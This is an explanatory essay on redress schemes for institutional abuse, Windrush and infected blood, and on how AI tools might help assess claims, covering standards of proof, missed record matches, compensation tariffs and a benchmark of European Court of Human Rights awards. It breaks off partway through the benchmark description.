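# Can AI systems reason well about compensation and restorative justice?

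## What redress is for and how a claim is decided

Redress is anything that those responsible for a wrong give to repair it: money, an apology, services, a corrected record or a promise of change. Its purpose differs from that of welfare, which responds to need, and from that of most funds for victims of crime, which work as public insurance against injuries the state did not inflict. Winter (2022), in *Introducing Monetary Redress*, treats redress as a way for an institution to meet the obligation it incurred by doing wrong.

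Large programmes of this kind are recent. Winter dates the first one for survivors of institutional abuse to 1993, when 565 former residents of two training schools received CDN$14.5 million in a settlement with several churches and the Canadian province of Ontario. Between 2006 and 2016, Canada paid over CDN$5 billion under its settlement with former pupils of residential schools for Indigenous children. In Britain, the schemes that the National Audit Office examined in 2026 had paid about £3.5 billion by February of that year, out of nearly £14.9 billion that departments expect to pay (*Government compensation schemes improve claims process but overall costs remain uncertain*).

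Most of these payments depend on a judgement about one person's past. Someone reads old files, weighs testimony, applies rules and writes a letter with the result. Language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, can attempt all of this work. Whether they can do it well depends on what it requires.

### Court, scheme or meeting

A person whom an institution has wronged can sue it for damages. Courts are independent of the government they judge. Winter's *What Makes Redress Better* counts the lack of that independence as a standing risk of state-run schemes, in which the state pays for its own misconduct. A judgment also settles who was liable. But the claimant has to meet the civil standard of proof, usually the balance of probabilities, which means the claimant's version must be the most likely one. Abuse from fifty years ago seldom leaves enough evidence to meet that standard,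 and a time limit may bar the claim before anyone looks at the evidence.

A redress scheme is an administrative body that pays people harmed by a known wrong without making each of them sue. In court the parties dispute liability, but in a scheme, as Winter explains, the state agrees at the outset to pay claims that meet certain conditions, and applicants then show that theirs do. This agreement need not be a legal admission. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2024) notes that some schemes that pay without established legal liability avoid the word "compensation". Schemes can use a lower standard of proof than courts, and they can compare hundreds of accounts of the same institution, where a court usually sees one.

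Redress programmes can also treat people badly. New Zealand took Keith Wiffin into care when he was ten, and staff at a state boys' home abused him. He first asked the responsible ministry for redress in 2003. He had little prospect of winning in court, so he entered the country's new programme in 2008. He spent two years in a process he called "thoroughly disrespectful and contemptuous", and then received NZ$20,000. Winter reports that survivors found the process personally difficult in every programme Winter knows of, though many also valued telling an official what had happened and hearing the official acknowledge it.

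The third route is a restorative process, in which victim and wrongdoer meet, usually with a facilitator, and work out together what should follow. Howard Zehr directed the first programme of such meetings in the United States. His book with Ali Gohar, *The Little Book of Restorative Justice* (2003), defines restorative justice as a process that involves, as far as possible, everyone with a stake in an offence in identifying and addressing together the harms, needs and obligations it has left. The criminologist John Braithwaite similarly describes it, in *Restorative Justice and De-Professionalization* (2004), as a process in which all those affected by an injustice can discuss how it affected them and decide what should repair the harm.

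Braithwaite puts conversation between victims and offenders at the centre of restorative justice. Zehr prefers a meeting but does not require one, and holds that victims have needs which justice must address even when nobody has identified the offender. This difference matters a lot for old institutional wrongs, because the offender is often dead.

Zehr contrasts restorative justice with punishment by the questions each starts with. A criminal court asks which law was broken, who broke it and what that person deserves. A restorative process asks who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet those needs. Zehr no longer regards restorative justice as necessarily the opposite of retribution. In New Zealand, where the family group conference is the standard response to most serious youth crime, the conference's plan can include punishment, and the victim, the offender and the police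 can each block the plan.

Three conditions that Zehr takes from Ron Claassen, a long-time practitioner, help show the contrast with compensation alone. Someone must acknowledge the wrong, the parties must restore the balance between them, and they must deal with what the offender will do in future. Sending a cheque can help restore the balance, but it doesn't meet the other two conditions.

Cochrane's *Restorative justice conferencing for reducing recidivism in young offenders*, a review of four randomised trials, found no difference in reoffending between young people who attended a conference and those who went to court. Victims may have been more satisfied, but the trials were of low quality. The College of Policing's *Restorative justice conferencing* reports a clearer benefit for victims, who were significantly more likely to feel they had received a sincere apology and less likely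 to want revenge. It also reports less reoffending when conferences were added to ordinary sanctions, but no difference when they were used alone. In New Zealand's official survey of 334 people who attended conferences in 2024, 82 per cent were pleased with the conference, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Over 80 percent pleased with restorative justice conferences*. That figure has no comparison group, and victims take part in conferences only if they choose to.

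None of these studies concerns a state answering for its institutions. Conferences are harder to use in such cases because they normally require an offender who admits some responsibility. If the people who ran a children's home are dead or infirm, officials who did nothing wrong have to stand in for them, and Winter doubts that this can satisfy a survivor's demand for accountability.

It is also unclear whether most survivors want a meeting first. Braithwaite writes that victims of crime care more about emotional than material repair. Winter cites a study of 564 survivors in Queensland, in which 59 per cent said that money had helped them as a form of redress and 44 per cent said that an apology had. In a Northern Ireland study of 43 survivors, 80 per cent asked for compensation, the most common request. Differences between the populations probably explain much of the gap between these findings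 and Braithwaite's claim. People who grew up in abusive institutions have high rates of illness, unemployment and homelessness, and money gives them choices that an apology does not.

### Five forms of reparation

The fullest official list of what a wrongdoer may owe is in the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005). The document covers gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the law of war. It creates no new legal duties, and many wrongs that schemes deal with fall outside its terms, but Winter derives criteria for judging redress schemes from it. It names five forms:

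- Restitution puts the victim back, where possible, in the situation before the violation. Examples are release from detention, restored citizenship, a return home, a job or property given back.
- Compensation is payment for damage that one can assess in economic terms, including physical and mental harm, lost education and earnings, "moral damage", and the cost of lawyers and treatment.
- Rehabilitation means medical and psychological care, together with legal and social services.
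- Satisfaction takes in a range of mostly symbolic measures: an end to continuing violations, public disclosure of the facts, the search for people who disappeared, a declaration restoring someone's reputation, an apology, sanctions against those liable, and memorials.
- Guarantees of non-repetition are reforms that make a recurrence less likely, such as stronger courts, training for officials and changes to the law.

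Under the principles, reparation should be proportional to the gravity of the violation and the harm suffered. A person counts as a victim even if no one has identified the perpetrator. If the liable party cannot or will not pay, the state should try to set up a national programme.

Moral damage, which includes pain and humiliation, has no market price, so an official needs more than the label "economically assessable" to decide how much compensation to pay. Schemes often use a tariff, a published table of amounts for each kind and severity of harm.

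### Wrongs that outlive the people involved

Claims get harder to decide as time passes. Records disappear and witnesses die. It can be hard to tell whether an illness at sixty began with abuse at nine or with something else. Once the direct victims are dead, their descendants may claim, which raises the question of whether anyone still owes anything.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued since 1992 that a change in circumstances can end an injustice. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) imagines a plain where each group has its own waterhole and there is enough water for all. One group, out of greed, unjustly forces its way into a neighbour's waterhole. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole nearby, including the intruders' own. Waldron argues that the intruders now have a claim to share the remaining waterhole, because anyone in the area would.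 Justice therefore requires their presence there, even though it was unjust before the drought. Waldron calls this supersession and applies it to land that settlers took from Māori in New Zealand, where the population is now about twenty times that of 1840 and almost nobody has anywhere else to go.

Waldron's argument depends on changed circumstances, and the passing of years alone is not enough. It concerns only who should hold the land today. He accepts that apologies are due and that descendants may be owed at least symbolic compensation.

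Caleb Harrison's reply, *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (2021), builds on that gap by distinguishing returning what was taken from making up for the taking. A thief who has wrecked a stolen bicycle cannot return it but still owes its owner something. Similarly, settlers' descendants might rightly keep the land but still owe payment for its use, an apology, or the restoration of the self-government that went with it. This seems right as far as it goes, but it concedes that the descendants may keep the land, which other critics do not concede. Douglas Sanderson argues, in an abstract that the law blog Turtle Talk posted as *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (2011), that the wrongs against Indigenous peoples are still going on, so there is no finished injustice for later events to supersede.

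Harrison's reply faces a second puzzle, Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a woman alive today has ancestors who were enslaved. To say that slavery injured her seems to mean that she is worse off than she would have been without it. But without slavery, her ancestors would have lived elsewhere, met other people and had other children, so she would not exist. If only an injured person has a claim, and if her life is worth living, she appears to have no claim.

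In *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, Lambrecht (2025) finds that no way of redefining injury saves the claim. If an act injures people only if it leaves them below some decent minimum, for instance, then the prosperous grandchildren of Jews who fled pogroms have no claim, and neither does the owner of a stolen bicycle who can easily afford another. Lambrecht instead bases the claim on the wrong. Someone who sleeps in a stranger's bed while the owner is away, and leaves no trace, has wronged the owner without making them worse off. This approach still has to explain how an act can wrong a person born long after it. One possibility, which the non-identity argument leaves open, is that a chain of later wrongs connects the original act to people now alive.

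The puzzle does not arise for most redress schemes, because their claimants are usually the people who were harmed, and they existed before the harm. It matters for claims over slavery and colonial land, and for anyone tempted to apply an argument about those claims to a living survivor of a children's home.

### One claim, from application to payment

The National Audit Office's *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026) covers four stages of a scheme: encouraging people to claim, assessing claims, making offers and paying. The claim below is invented, with details taken from several real programmes that Winter's *Assessing Redress Claims* compares.

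The designers of a redress scheme decide what it covers before claimants hear of it. A claimant of seventy might say that staff beat her in a church-run children's home, where she spent fourteen months when she was nine. Her eligibility depends on whether the designers chose to cover that home, those years, and beatings that may have been lawful at the time. They also decide how much to tell claimants about the assessment criteria. Western Australia kept its scheme's criteria confidential for fear of publishing a "cheat sheet". Winter thinks the case for openness is stronger, partly because claimants who know what counts can leave out painful material that does not.

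How well she fills in the form will depend on her schooling, and officials must decide whether to help her or judge the form as it stands. Next they decide how urgent the claim is. Scotland's scheme would pay her £10,000 at this point because she is over sixty-eight. This is an interim payment, which is part of an award paid before the full decision.

The assessor then checks her claim by looking for her name in the home's registers and comparing her account with those of other residents. Many schemes require only that an account be plausible or reasonably likely. If hers falls short of that standard, the assessor can refuse the claim or wait for more evidence. Canada's compensation programme for abuse in residential schools delayed deciding some weak claims in case a later claimant independently named the same offender.

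If the assessor accepts her account, someone has to set the amount. Ireland's programme for women who had been confined and made to work in the church-run Magdalene laundries paid by length of stay. Under that rule, her payment would be calculated from her fourteen months. If a scheme pays by severity, whoever sets the amount has to judge how bad the beatings were and perhaps how they affected her later life.

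Finally, the scheme decides how much of its reasoning to include in the letter giving the claimant an offer or a nil award, meaning that she gets no money. She can accept the decision or, in many schemes, ask for a review. An Australian interviewee told Winter that survivors find a disappointing offer much easier to accept once someone has shown them how the figure was reached. Any payment follows, sometimes with an apology.

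### Where an AI system could come in

An AI system could take any of five roles in this woman's claim:

- organising records: transcribing the registers, say, and finding the entries that name her;
- flagging files for attention because they look urgent, incomplete or fraudulent;
- drafting a summary of her evidence, or the decision letter, for an official to correct;
- recommending a finding or an amount that an official then accepts or rejects;
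- deciding the claim, with no human review, which is a check by a person before the output takes effect.

The list runs from less to more formal power, but formal power doesn't reliably predict how much damage an error can do. If the system misses her name in a register, the official who decides the claim may never learn that the entry exists, whereas someone can read a wrong recommendation and question it.

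A study outside the field of claims gives some idea of how often a language model makes mistakes when sorting documents. *What Comes After Harm* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies and governments do after an AI system has hurt someone. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, label 1,060 incident records by the kind of response and who made it. In a sample of 200 incidents, its labels matched human labels 87 per cent of the time for the response and 79 per cent for who made it. That is accurate enough to show a broad pattern, in which 54 per cent of incidents led to some acknowledgment and only 15 per cent to any remedy. It would not be accurate enough for a claim file, where the decision often depends on who did what to whom. Xiao and colleagues treat the method as a way to find large-scale patterns and leave interpretation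 to people.

Some of the work hardly needs a language model. Once someone has established the length of stay, ordinary software can multiply months by a rate. Winter compares an assessor who follows fixed rules to a Turing machine, the mathematician's model of a computer. A language model would face a harder test in weighing considerations that no rule weighs in advance, such as the severity of a beating or the reliability of a sixty-year-old memory.

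Reasoning well about such a claim means reaching a defensible result for the right reasons, in a way the claimant can follow and challenge. The standard is "defensible" rather than "correct" because informed people disagree about what redress someone should receive for fourteen months of beatings, and there is no authoritative answer to check against. Some results are still indefensible, such as paying her half of what the scheme paid another resident with the same history.

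The reasons for a decision matter because a model can reach a sound result by luck. If it accepts the woman's account because she writes fluently, it gets her case right but will reject the equally true account of a man who left school at twelve. The reasons also have to be specific enough for her to follow them and challenge a mistake, such as the assessor counting eleven months in the home when she was there for fourteen. An explanation that a model composes afterwards will help her only if it describes the steps that actually produced the figure.

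## Deciding who qualifies when records are missing

Before anyone can count the months that the seventy-year-old woman spent in the children's home, someone has to establish that she lived there. The best evidence would be the home's register. But as in many redress claims, the organisation that did the harm also kept the records, and it may have lost the register, destroyed it or never filled it in properly.

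In *The Evidentiary Process*, Winter reports that institutions never created many of the relevant records, that others have gone missing, and that some contain false information. One Australian survivor found "nice" stories on file about things that never happened. Even well-kept files seldom mention abuse, and a therapist who had worked with Irish claimants told Winter that very few files confirmed an allegation. A register can show that a child lived in a home, but usually not what happened to her there.

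Britain's Windrush Compensation Scheme has a related problem. From 2012 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, required people to prove their immigration status before they could use public services, rent a home or work. The National Audit Office explains that some people who had come lawfully from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries decades earlier could not prove theirs. The scheme compensates them for what they lost as a result, but the Home Office runs it, so claimants have to prove their losses to the department that required the documents they lacked.

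GMIAU's *Ethel and Albert's fight for Windrush Compensation is not over* describes one such claimant, a nurse from what is now Zimbabwe. In 1975 she received permission to stay in Britain indefinitely, with a stamp in her passport to prove it. The passport expired in 1981. She did not know she could transfer the stamp, so she travelled on a passport without one. The Home Office has repeatedly refused her compensation. GMIAU, an immigration advice unit in Manchester, is bringing a legal challenge against the scheme, so this is one side's account.

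### How sure the assessor has to be

When the Windrush scheme opened in 2019, caseworkers had to apply something close to the criminal standard of proof to some kinds of claim. They had to be sure, or satisfied "beyond reasonable doubt". In October 2020 the Home Office moved every category of claim to the balance of probabilities. Its current caseworker guidance, *Windrush Compensation Scheme* (2026), defines this as being more than 50 per cent sure.

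Caseworkers can reach that level by combining documents with circumstantial evidence. A tax record, for example, might confirm that someone's job ended but not why. Under the guidance, they should search the Home Office's files and ask other departments before going back to the claimant, and they should not keep asking for papers the claimant does not have. Community groups told the National Audit Office that the scheme still demands too much evidence, particularly when records are missing because of the Home Office's own failings.

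The balance of probabilities also applies in the Infected Blood Compensation Scheme, which pays people whom the National Health Service infected through contaminated blood, and their families. The evidence for claims varies a lot. *Infected Blood Compensation Authority Independent Review* (Urch and Hobbs, 2025) found that approvals for the first group of claimants relied on information from older support schemes and a manual identity check. Later groups have no history with those schemes. Some are military veterans who received infected blood in British military hospitals in Germany that no longer exist.

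Canada tried to avoid the problem by basing its Common Experience Payment on how long former pupils had attended residential schools, without requiring them to prove abuse. The state took on most of the search for records. But the records were bad, so the programme ran slower than its designers expected, and many claimants disputed the result. Winter thinks claimants might have pointed out mistakes in the files if they had been able to see them.

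An invented example shows what changes between these standards and the looser ones, such as "reasonably likely", that many schemes use. Suppose that 1,000 people claim, and that an assessor sorts them by the evidence that survives:

- 400 have good records, and 98 per cent of these claims are genuine (392 people).
- 300 have partial records, and 70 per cent are genuine (210 people).
- 200 have only their own testimony, and 40 per cent are genuine (80 people).
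- 100 have accounts that conflict with reliable records, and 5 per cent are genuine (5 people).

The assessor knows these percentages but cannot tell which individuals are genuine, so each group stands or falls together.

| Standard of proof | Groups that receive payment | Genuine claimants refused | False claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure (about 95 per cent) | Good records | 295 | 8 |
| More likely than not (over 50 per cent) | Good or partial records | 85 | 98 |
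| Reasonably likely (here, over a third) | All except conflicting accounts | 5 | 218 |

A move from the first standard to the second, like the Home Office's in 2020, allows 210 more genuine claimants to qualify and adds 90 wrong payments. Moving to the third allows another 80 to qualify and adds 120 more wrong payments.

The balance of probabilities produces the fewest mistakes, with 183 against 303 for the stricter standard and 223 for the looser one. This holds whenever the percentages are accurate, because the standard always selects the decision more likely to be right. But it is the best standard only if refusing a genuine claim is as bad as paying a false one. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is genuine, *R* the harm of refusing a genuine claim and *W* the harm of paying a false one. The assessor should pay when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when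 *p* is above *W* / (*W* + *R*). If a wrong refusal is twice as bad as a wrong payment, the threshold falls to one third.

Requiring a 95 per cent probability that a claimant qualifies makes sense only if a wrong payment is nineteen times as bad as a wrong refusal. Criminal courts have reason to set a similar threshold, because their mistakes can send innocent people to prison. It seems hard to justify in a scheme where the state already accepts that it did harm.

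Wrong payments still do harm beyond the money lost. Winter argues that if the public comes to see claimants as cheats, payments do less to acknowledge what genuine survivors went through. Schemes rarely look for fraud. Winter knows of one review that did, and it found numerous cases, including a claimant whose mother lied for him. Urch and Hobbs report that government fraud specialists suggest a significant share of future claims to the infected blood scheme could be fraudulent. The National Audit Office nevertheless concluded that officials must accept some risk of paying ineligible people. Winter adds that quietly paying some false claims may be more efficient than trying to disprove them.

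### What claimants put on the form

The assessor in the example knew how likely each group's claims were to be genuine. A real assessor has to estimate this, often from what the claimant wrote on a form, and the form influences what claimants write.

Winter gives an example from Australia's National Redress Scheme, which covers people who suffered sexual abuse as children in institutions. Many girls in care had to undergo unnecessary internal examinations for venereal disease. The scheme pays only for sexual abuse, or for other abuse that accompanied it, and asks applicants on its form to describe their experience of sexual abuse. Survivors now claim for those examinations as sexual abuse. Winter suggests that under different rules, some of them might have described the same events as physical assault or medical malpractice.

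Differences in wording can mislead any person or machine that checks a form against an earlier statement. A woman may have told a doctor in 1985 about a rough examination and later told the scheme about sexual abuse, and the change may come from the question on the form. Asking twice can reduce the problem. The form for Canada's programme for abuse in residential schools had a table that used the programme's own categories, followed by space for claimants to describe events in their own words.

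People can remember events that never happened, and they can leave out events that did. In an experiment that Winter describes, researchers showed people a doctored childhood photograph of themselves in a hot air balloon, and nearly half came up with some memory of the ride. Yet a review that compared adults' accounts of childhood abuse with records made near the time found that people who reported abuse tended to be right. They more often erred by leaving events out, omitting about a third of those documented. A legal service in Western Australia reported that its clients often received less than they were due because they were reluctant to say everything.

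Winter expects a claimant's interview to differ from the written application and does not treat the difference as proof of dishonesty, because trauma can fragment memory and people often recall more each time they testify. A language model that marked down every inconsistency would refuse honest people, but it shouldn't accept every account either. Winter points to the false allegations of satanic ritual abuse in the 1980s and 1990s, when some investigators thought it disrespectful to check basic facts and innocent people went to prison.

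### How people have decided Windrush claims

Any AI system that helps assess evidence should be compared with what officials achieve without it. The Windrush scheme has one of the better-documented records. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office had concluded 9,224 claims by January 2026. It paid 3,148 of them, about a third, and made nil awards on 5,203, or 56 per cent. The remaining 873 came from people who were ineligible or withdrew.

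A nil award means that the Home Office accepts someone is eligible for the scheme but finds no loss that the scheme covers. The department says the rate is high because some people had their status confirmed without having suffered financially, while others suffered things outside the scheme's terms, such as racism when they arrived in Britain. This may well explain many of the nil awards, but the total also includes people who could not prove what they lost. The Windrush Commissioner, who oversees the government's response to the scandal, plans to examine a sample of nil awards to find out the reasons for them.

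There is firmer evidence that officials have mishandled some claims. In 2024, Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the Windrush Compensation Scheme had wrongly told people they were ineligible and had failed to look at all the evidence they sent. A year later, the Ombudsman found that another family had not received proper compensation, according to the European Network of Ombudsmen's *Windrush Compensation Scheme improvements called for after another family impacted by failings* (2025).

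Westminster Brief's *Windrush Compensation Scheme* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords exchange in which a minister said that 504 of 2,656 requests for a first review (19 per cent) had led to a change, as had 116 of 747 requests for a second (16 per cent). These figures are only a rough guide to the error rate for the whole scheme, because claimants choose whether to ask for a review and some changes may reflect new evidence. The minister may also have counted only completed reviews, since the National Audit Office recorded 3,192 requests for a first review by January.

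In the same exchange, on 2 June 2026, Baroness Benjamin told the Lords that claimants had complained of misread evidence and inconsistent decisions "even between siblings" (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, 2026). The Law Gazette reported that Dawn Butler MP told the House of Commons that members of the same family with the same case had received nothing, £10,000 or £40,000. These are serious allegations, but neither politician gave details of the claims. Siblings can have different losses, and a fair assessor would pay them different amounts if, for example, one lost a job and the other had already retired.

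Benjamin also compared typical awards of £11,400 without a lawyer and £83,200 with one, "for the same claim". Legal Futures' *Windrush compensation scheme “too complex” without lawyers* traces these figures to a 2025 report by the legal charity JUSTICE, Sussex University and others. The minister replied that people with lawyers might have had stronger claims to begin with, but acknowledged that the government had not researched the question. His explanation does not cover the cases that community groups described to the National Audit Office, in which the Home Office turned down a claim and then paid it after a solicitor resubmitted it, because the claimant's history was the same and the evidence was presented differently.

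### Two schemes that use AI on old records

The Infected Blood Compensation Authority faces a similar shortage of evidence. In *Using data to pay infected blood compensation* (2025), its deputy director of data describes piecing together a claim when records have been lost or destroyed.

The Infected Blood Compensation Authority tells claimants in its privacy notice that it may use AI and machine learning to organise and link records, for instance by connecting supporting documents to a claim. It says it will not use them to make decisions about people or their claims. A claim manager calculates the compensation, makes the offer and shares the information behind it. The authority says it regularly tests its automated methods for accuracy and fairness, but it does not describe the tests or publish results in the notice. It says only that it "may" use AI, so it is unclear how much it does,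 if at all.

In their review of the authority for the government, Urch and Hobbs reported in October 2025 that it still worked largely by hand. They supported its care in considering AI, given the limits of the historical data and the ethical questions. Even the first group's claims, which had the best records, had some data gaps and errors. A tool built on those files may work much less well for a veteran whose hospital has closed, or for the family of someone who died decades ago.

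Australia's National Redress Scheme has gone further. It opened in 2018 and had received almost 64,000 applications by mid-2025. *Officials turn to AI to speed up sexual assault claims*, an agency report by Garbutt-Young that Michael West Media carried on 4 June 2026, covered Senate committee testimony by Michael Lye, head of the Department of Social Services. Lye said AI was helping the department make "faster decisions". It could help staff confirm more quickly when someone was at an institution and whether a known offender was there too. Staff still reviewed all the decisions, and the department's website described the process. Lye also spoke of AI's potential to reduce manual work, so it is unclear how many of these checks already used AI.

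The department's public statement from January 2026 gave a different impression. In it, the department said that it did not use AI for "decision making and administrative action" or in activities that would significantly affect individuals. It did not mention the redress scheme. ANU Cybernetics' *Department of Social Services*, a page that tracks changes to the statement, preserves the text. The version recorded there on 1 May still had the January date and did not mention the scheme.

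The latest version of the Department of Social Services' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, dated 20 October 2026, fills part of the gap by disclosing that the department uses AI to turn scanned and handwritten redress applications into text and to help staff extract relevant information. An authorised staff member must check the text against the original application before anyone makes a decision. The department no longer lists "decision making and administrative action" among the uses it rules out. It still maintains that none of its uses would significantly affect individuals, and the statement does not mention checking dates or offenders.

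The January statement may have been true when the department issued it, because the redress work may have started later. The October statement is harder to reconcile with Lye's testimony. Extracting information from an application could include the dates a claimant gives, but confirming those dates means comparing them with something else. If a tool helps establish that a known offender worked in the home where a claimant lived, it could greatly affect her claim. The department's position makes sense only if a use stops being significant once a staff member reviews the output.

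### How a missed match can decide a claim

That position does not account for searches that find nothing. Take 100 claimants whose accounts each look 75 per cent likely to be true before anyone searches the registers of a children's home. If that estimate is right, 75 of them lived there. Suppose the surviving registers have entries for 60 of those 75. A search that finds every entry and links nobody wrongly confirms those 60 and leaves 40 people without a match, 15 of whom lived in the home. Each of the 40 now has a 15 in 40, or 38 per cent, chance of having lived there, so an assessor deciding on the balance of probabilities refuses all 40 claims.

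Now suppose the search tool, which only links records, misses a quarter of the entries, perhaps because a clerk misspelt a surname or wrote down a stepfather's. It confirms 45 people and leaves 55 without a match. Thirty of those 55 lived in the home, so the likelihood that any one of them did is 55 per cent, which is enough to pay. A human assessor decides every claim, but one who believes the tool finds everything will still put the likelihood at 38 per cent and refuse all 55. Thirty genuine claimants get nothing, including 15 who have an entry in the register.

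Human review is much better at catching wrong links than missed ones. If a tool attaches another woman's entry to the file, the assessor can notice that the date of birth is wrong, but if the tool misses an entry, the assessor has nothing to check. The Australian check of converted text against the original application should catch a misread date on the form, but it will not reveal an entry in an old register that nobody retrieved.

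A search for known offenders may also return no match when a claimant is the first to name an abuser, however good the software is, because officials often learn of offenders through earlier complaints. An assessor who counts the lack of a match against the claim penalises the claimant for coming forward early.

A similar error happened outside redress when Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for 23,000 families because data falsely showed they had emigrated. *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*, a Morning Star report on a National Audit Office investigation, adds that officials had removed a check against payroll tax records, which might have shown that a parent was still working in Britain.

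An assessor can't judge what "no match" means without knowing how often the tool misses an entry that exists. Neither the infected blood authority nor the Australian department gives an error rate in its public account of its AI use. Either could measure its tool's miss rate by having staff search a sample of registers by hand and count the entries the tool missed. They would need separate figures for people who changed their names and for badly damaged records, since a low overall rate could hide a high one in those groups.

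The same test should cover the staff, who also miss entries. The Ombudsman's findings on Windrush show that officials do not always read everything a claimant sends. A tool that goes through every page might find evidence that a hurried caseworker would miss. Without figures for both the staff and the tools, nobody outside these organisations can tell whether the tools have made wrong refusals more or less common.

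Claimants can also catch some errors themselves. The infected blood authority has promised to share the information behind an offer, which gives claimants an opportunity that Winter thought Canadian claimants should have had. It would help more if claim managers also told them which records were searched and under which names. A woman who sees that nobody searched under her stepfather's surname can ask for another search.

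## Setting an amount in proportion to the harm

Suppose the assessor finds the woman in the register and accepts that staff beat her during her fourteen months in the home. The scheme must then pay her, but her file contains no figure to start from.

Other kinds of loss do come with figures. *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), which covers traffic claims, gives an example in which an accident costs 5,275.6 yuan and the party with primary responsibility owes 70 per cent of that, or 3,692.92 yuan. Anyone who knows the loss and the share of blame can check that answer, but there is no such check on an award for the woman's pain and humiliation, which lawyers call non-pecuniary damage. She can still ask for proportionality, meaning that people who suffered worse should receive more than she does and people who suffered similarly should receive about the same.

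### Putting a price on suffering

A tariff settles most of how much each person will receive before anyone claims. The simplest kind pays by length of stay, as Ireland did for the women of the Magdalene laundries. Claimants can check the amount themselves, but it doesn't depend on what happened to them during the stay. A child who was beaten throughout a fourteen-month stay would receive less than a child who stayed twenty months and was never physically abused.

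Other schemes grade severity. Western Australia's scheme sorted claims into "moderate", "serious", "severe" and "very severe". As Winter explains in *Assessing Redress Claims*, its assessors considered the number of incidents, how long they went on, the child's age, the harm and the length of recovery, but no rule fixed how much each should count. Ireland's scheme for people abused in children's institutions had assessors choose a score within a set range for each of four categories. Its normal maximum was €300,000, with up to 20 per cent more in exceptional cases. For its higher payments, Queensland added up scores from seven categories. Claimants with fourteen points or fewer received only the basic payment given to every accepted claimant, so a single point could determine whether someone received more.

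Whoever writes such a table decides which harms are worse. Queensland gave injuries suffered in care more weight than later damage, which Winter suspects did not match the experience of many survivors. Cindy Hanson, who studied Canada's compensation programme for abuse in residential schools, objected that it defined the most severe sexual abuse by penetration and so played down assaults by women. Western Australia's "moderate" category included multiple physical assaults and loss of contact with family, and Winter calls that label clearly unacceptable. Some survivors reject grading altogether, and one critic compared a points system to "some kind of diabolical board game". Yet the schemes that graded harm attracted far more applicants than their designers expected, so many survivors evidently preferred a graded payment to none.

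*Soppia* (2025) adapts the points method for language models, using a prompt that has a model assess twelve criteria of non-pecuniary harm and propose a range of compensation. Whether the damage is temporary or permanent has a weight of 2.5, the persistence of the consequences 2, and the pain the victim endured only 1.5. At least two criteria therefore count lasting harm, and someone who suffered terribly as a child but recovered would score low. This is almost the reverse of Queensland's choice. The weights are at least published, so people can argue about them.

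An assessor can also compare a claim with earlier awards and judge whether the harm was more or less serious in each case. This gives similar cases similar awards if the earlier awards were sound, but the first claims have no earlier awards for comparison. Winter suggests a database of anonymised example decisions that both assessors and survivors can consult. Having two or more assessors decide together also helps, because each must justify the figure to the others.

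The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. When it finds a violation, it can award money for suffering "on an equitable basis", which in practice means an amount the judges think fair in the circumstances. The court has no tariff or formula for setting that amount. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that the judges consider the applicant's position, the context of the violation and economic conditions in the country, and that they don't have to give detailed reasons for the figure.

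### Order and scale

Proportionate awards should be the right size, and they should rise with the severity of the harm. An old example from GPT-4 shows that a model can come close on size and still get the order wrong. *Optimizing Numerical Estimation and Operational Efficiency in the Legal Domain* (2024) reports the model's estimates of compensation in five Taiwanese cases of lost fingers. Three of the estimates matched the courts' awards exactly. In the other two cases, the model gave 260,000 Taiwan dollars for the loss of three fingers and 250,000 for the loss of four, the reverse of what the courts had awarded.

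The average error across the five cases was only 4,000 Taiwan dollars, about 2 per cent of the average award, but a person who lost one more finger than another would have received less. A model that doubled each of the courts' awards would have ranked the cases in the same order as the courts, but its average error would have been 212,000 Taiwan dollars.

When every amount is too high or too low by the same factor, a compensation scheme can correct them all by multiplying by one number. But someone has to look at the claims again if the amounts rank them in the wrong order.

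### The Post Office standard

Few governments have said how much compensation is enough. Britain has done so for people the Post Office wrongly pursued, and in many cases prosecuted, over shortfalls that its faulty Horizon software reported at the branches they ran. A public inquiry recommended that the government explain its promise of "full and fair" redress, and the Department for Business and Trade did so in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2025).

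"Full" compensation means at least as much as a court would award in damages. For financial losses, it means putting postmasters in the financial position they would have been in without the scandal. Where several amounts would be appropriate, decision makers should take "a generous approach to assessing within that range".

"Fair" covers both the amount and the process. The schemes should acknowledge the lifelong effects on postmasters and the years when nobody believed them, even if that means awarding more than a court would. Postmasters should have the benefit of the doubt where that is fair, partly because the Post Office itself withheld or destroyed some of the evidence. People with similar experiences should receive broadly consistent amounts.

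The Inquiry had made a more definite recommendation, that claimants should receive what a judge would award "at the top end of the appropriate range of damages" (reproduced in the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)*, 2025). The department marked this as accepted, but a generous figure within a range may be well below the top. The statement also doesn't specify how much fairness adds to a court award. Two conscientious assessors could apply it to the same claim and reach different amounts.

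Several other rules in the Post Office schemes can only raise awards. In the largest scheme, the first offer cannot be lower than the sum an independent panel recommends. In the scheme for postmasters who had sued the Post Office as a group, the department agreed to top up past panel awards that were below its own final offer.

Anyone who applies the minimum in the "full" standard has to estimate what a court would award. Language models can attempt this, and researchers can test their estimates against the Strasbourg court's judgments.

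### Testing models on 14,575 judgments

Pu and colleagues built a benchmark, ECtHR-NPD, from the court's English-language judgments. They began with 18,367 and removed those where the court found no violation or where they could not isolate the award for suffering. Of the remaining 14,575, they used the oldest 10,217 to train models and the next 1,461 to tune them. The test set contains the latest 2,897, from December 2021 to March 2026. Splitting the cases by date keeps the trained models from learning from judgments later than those they have to predict.

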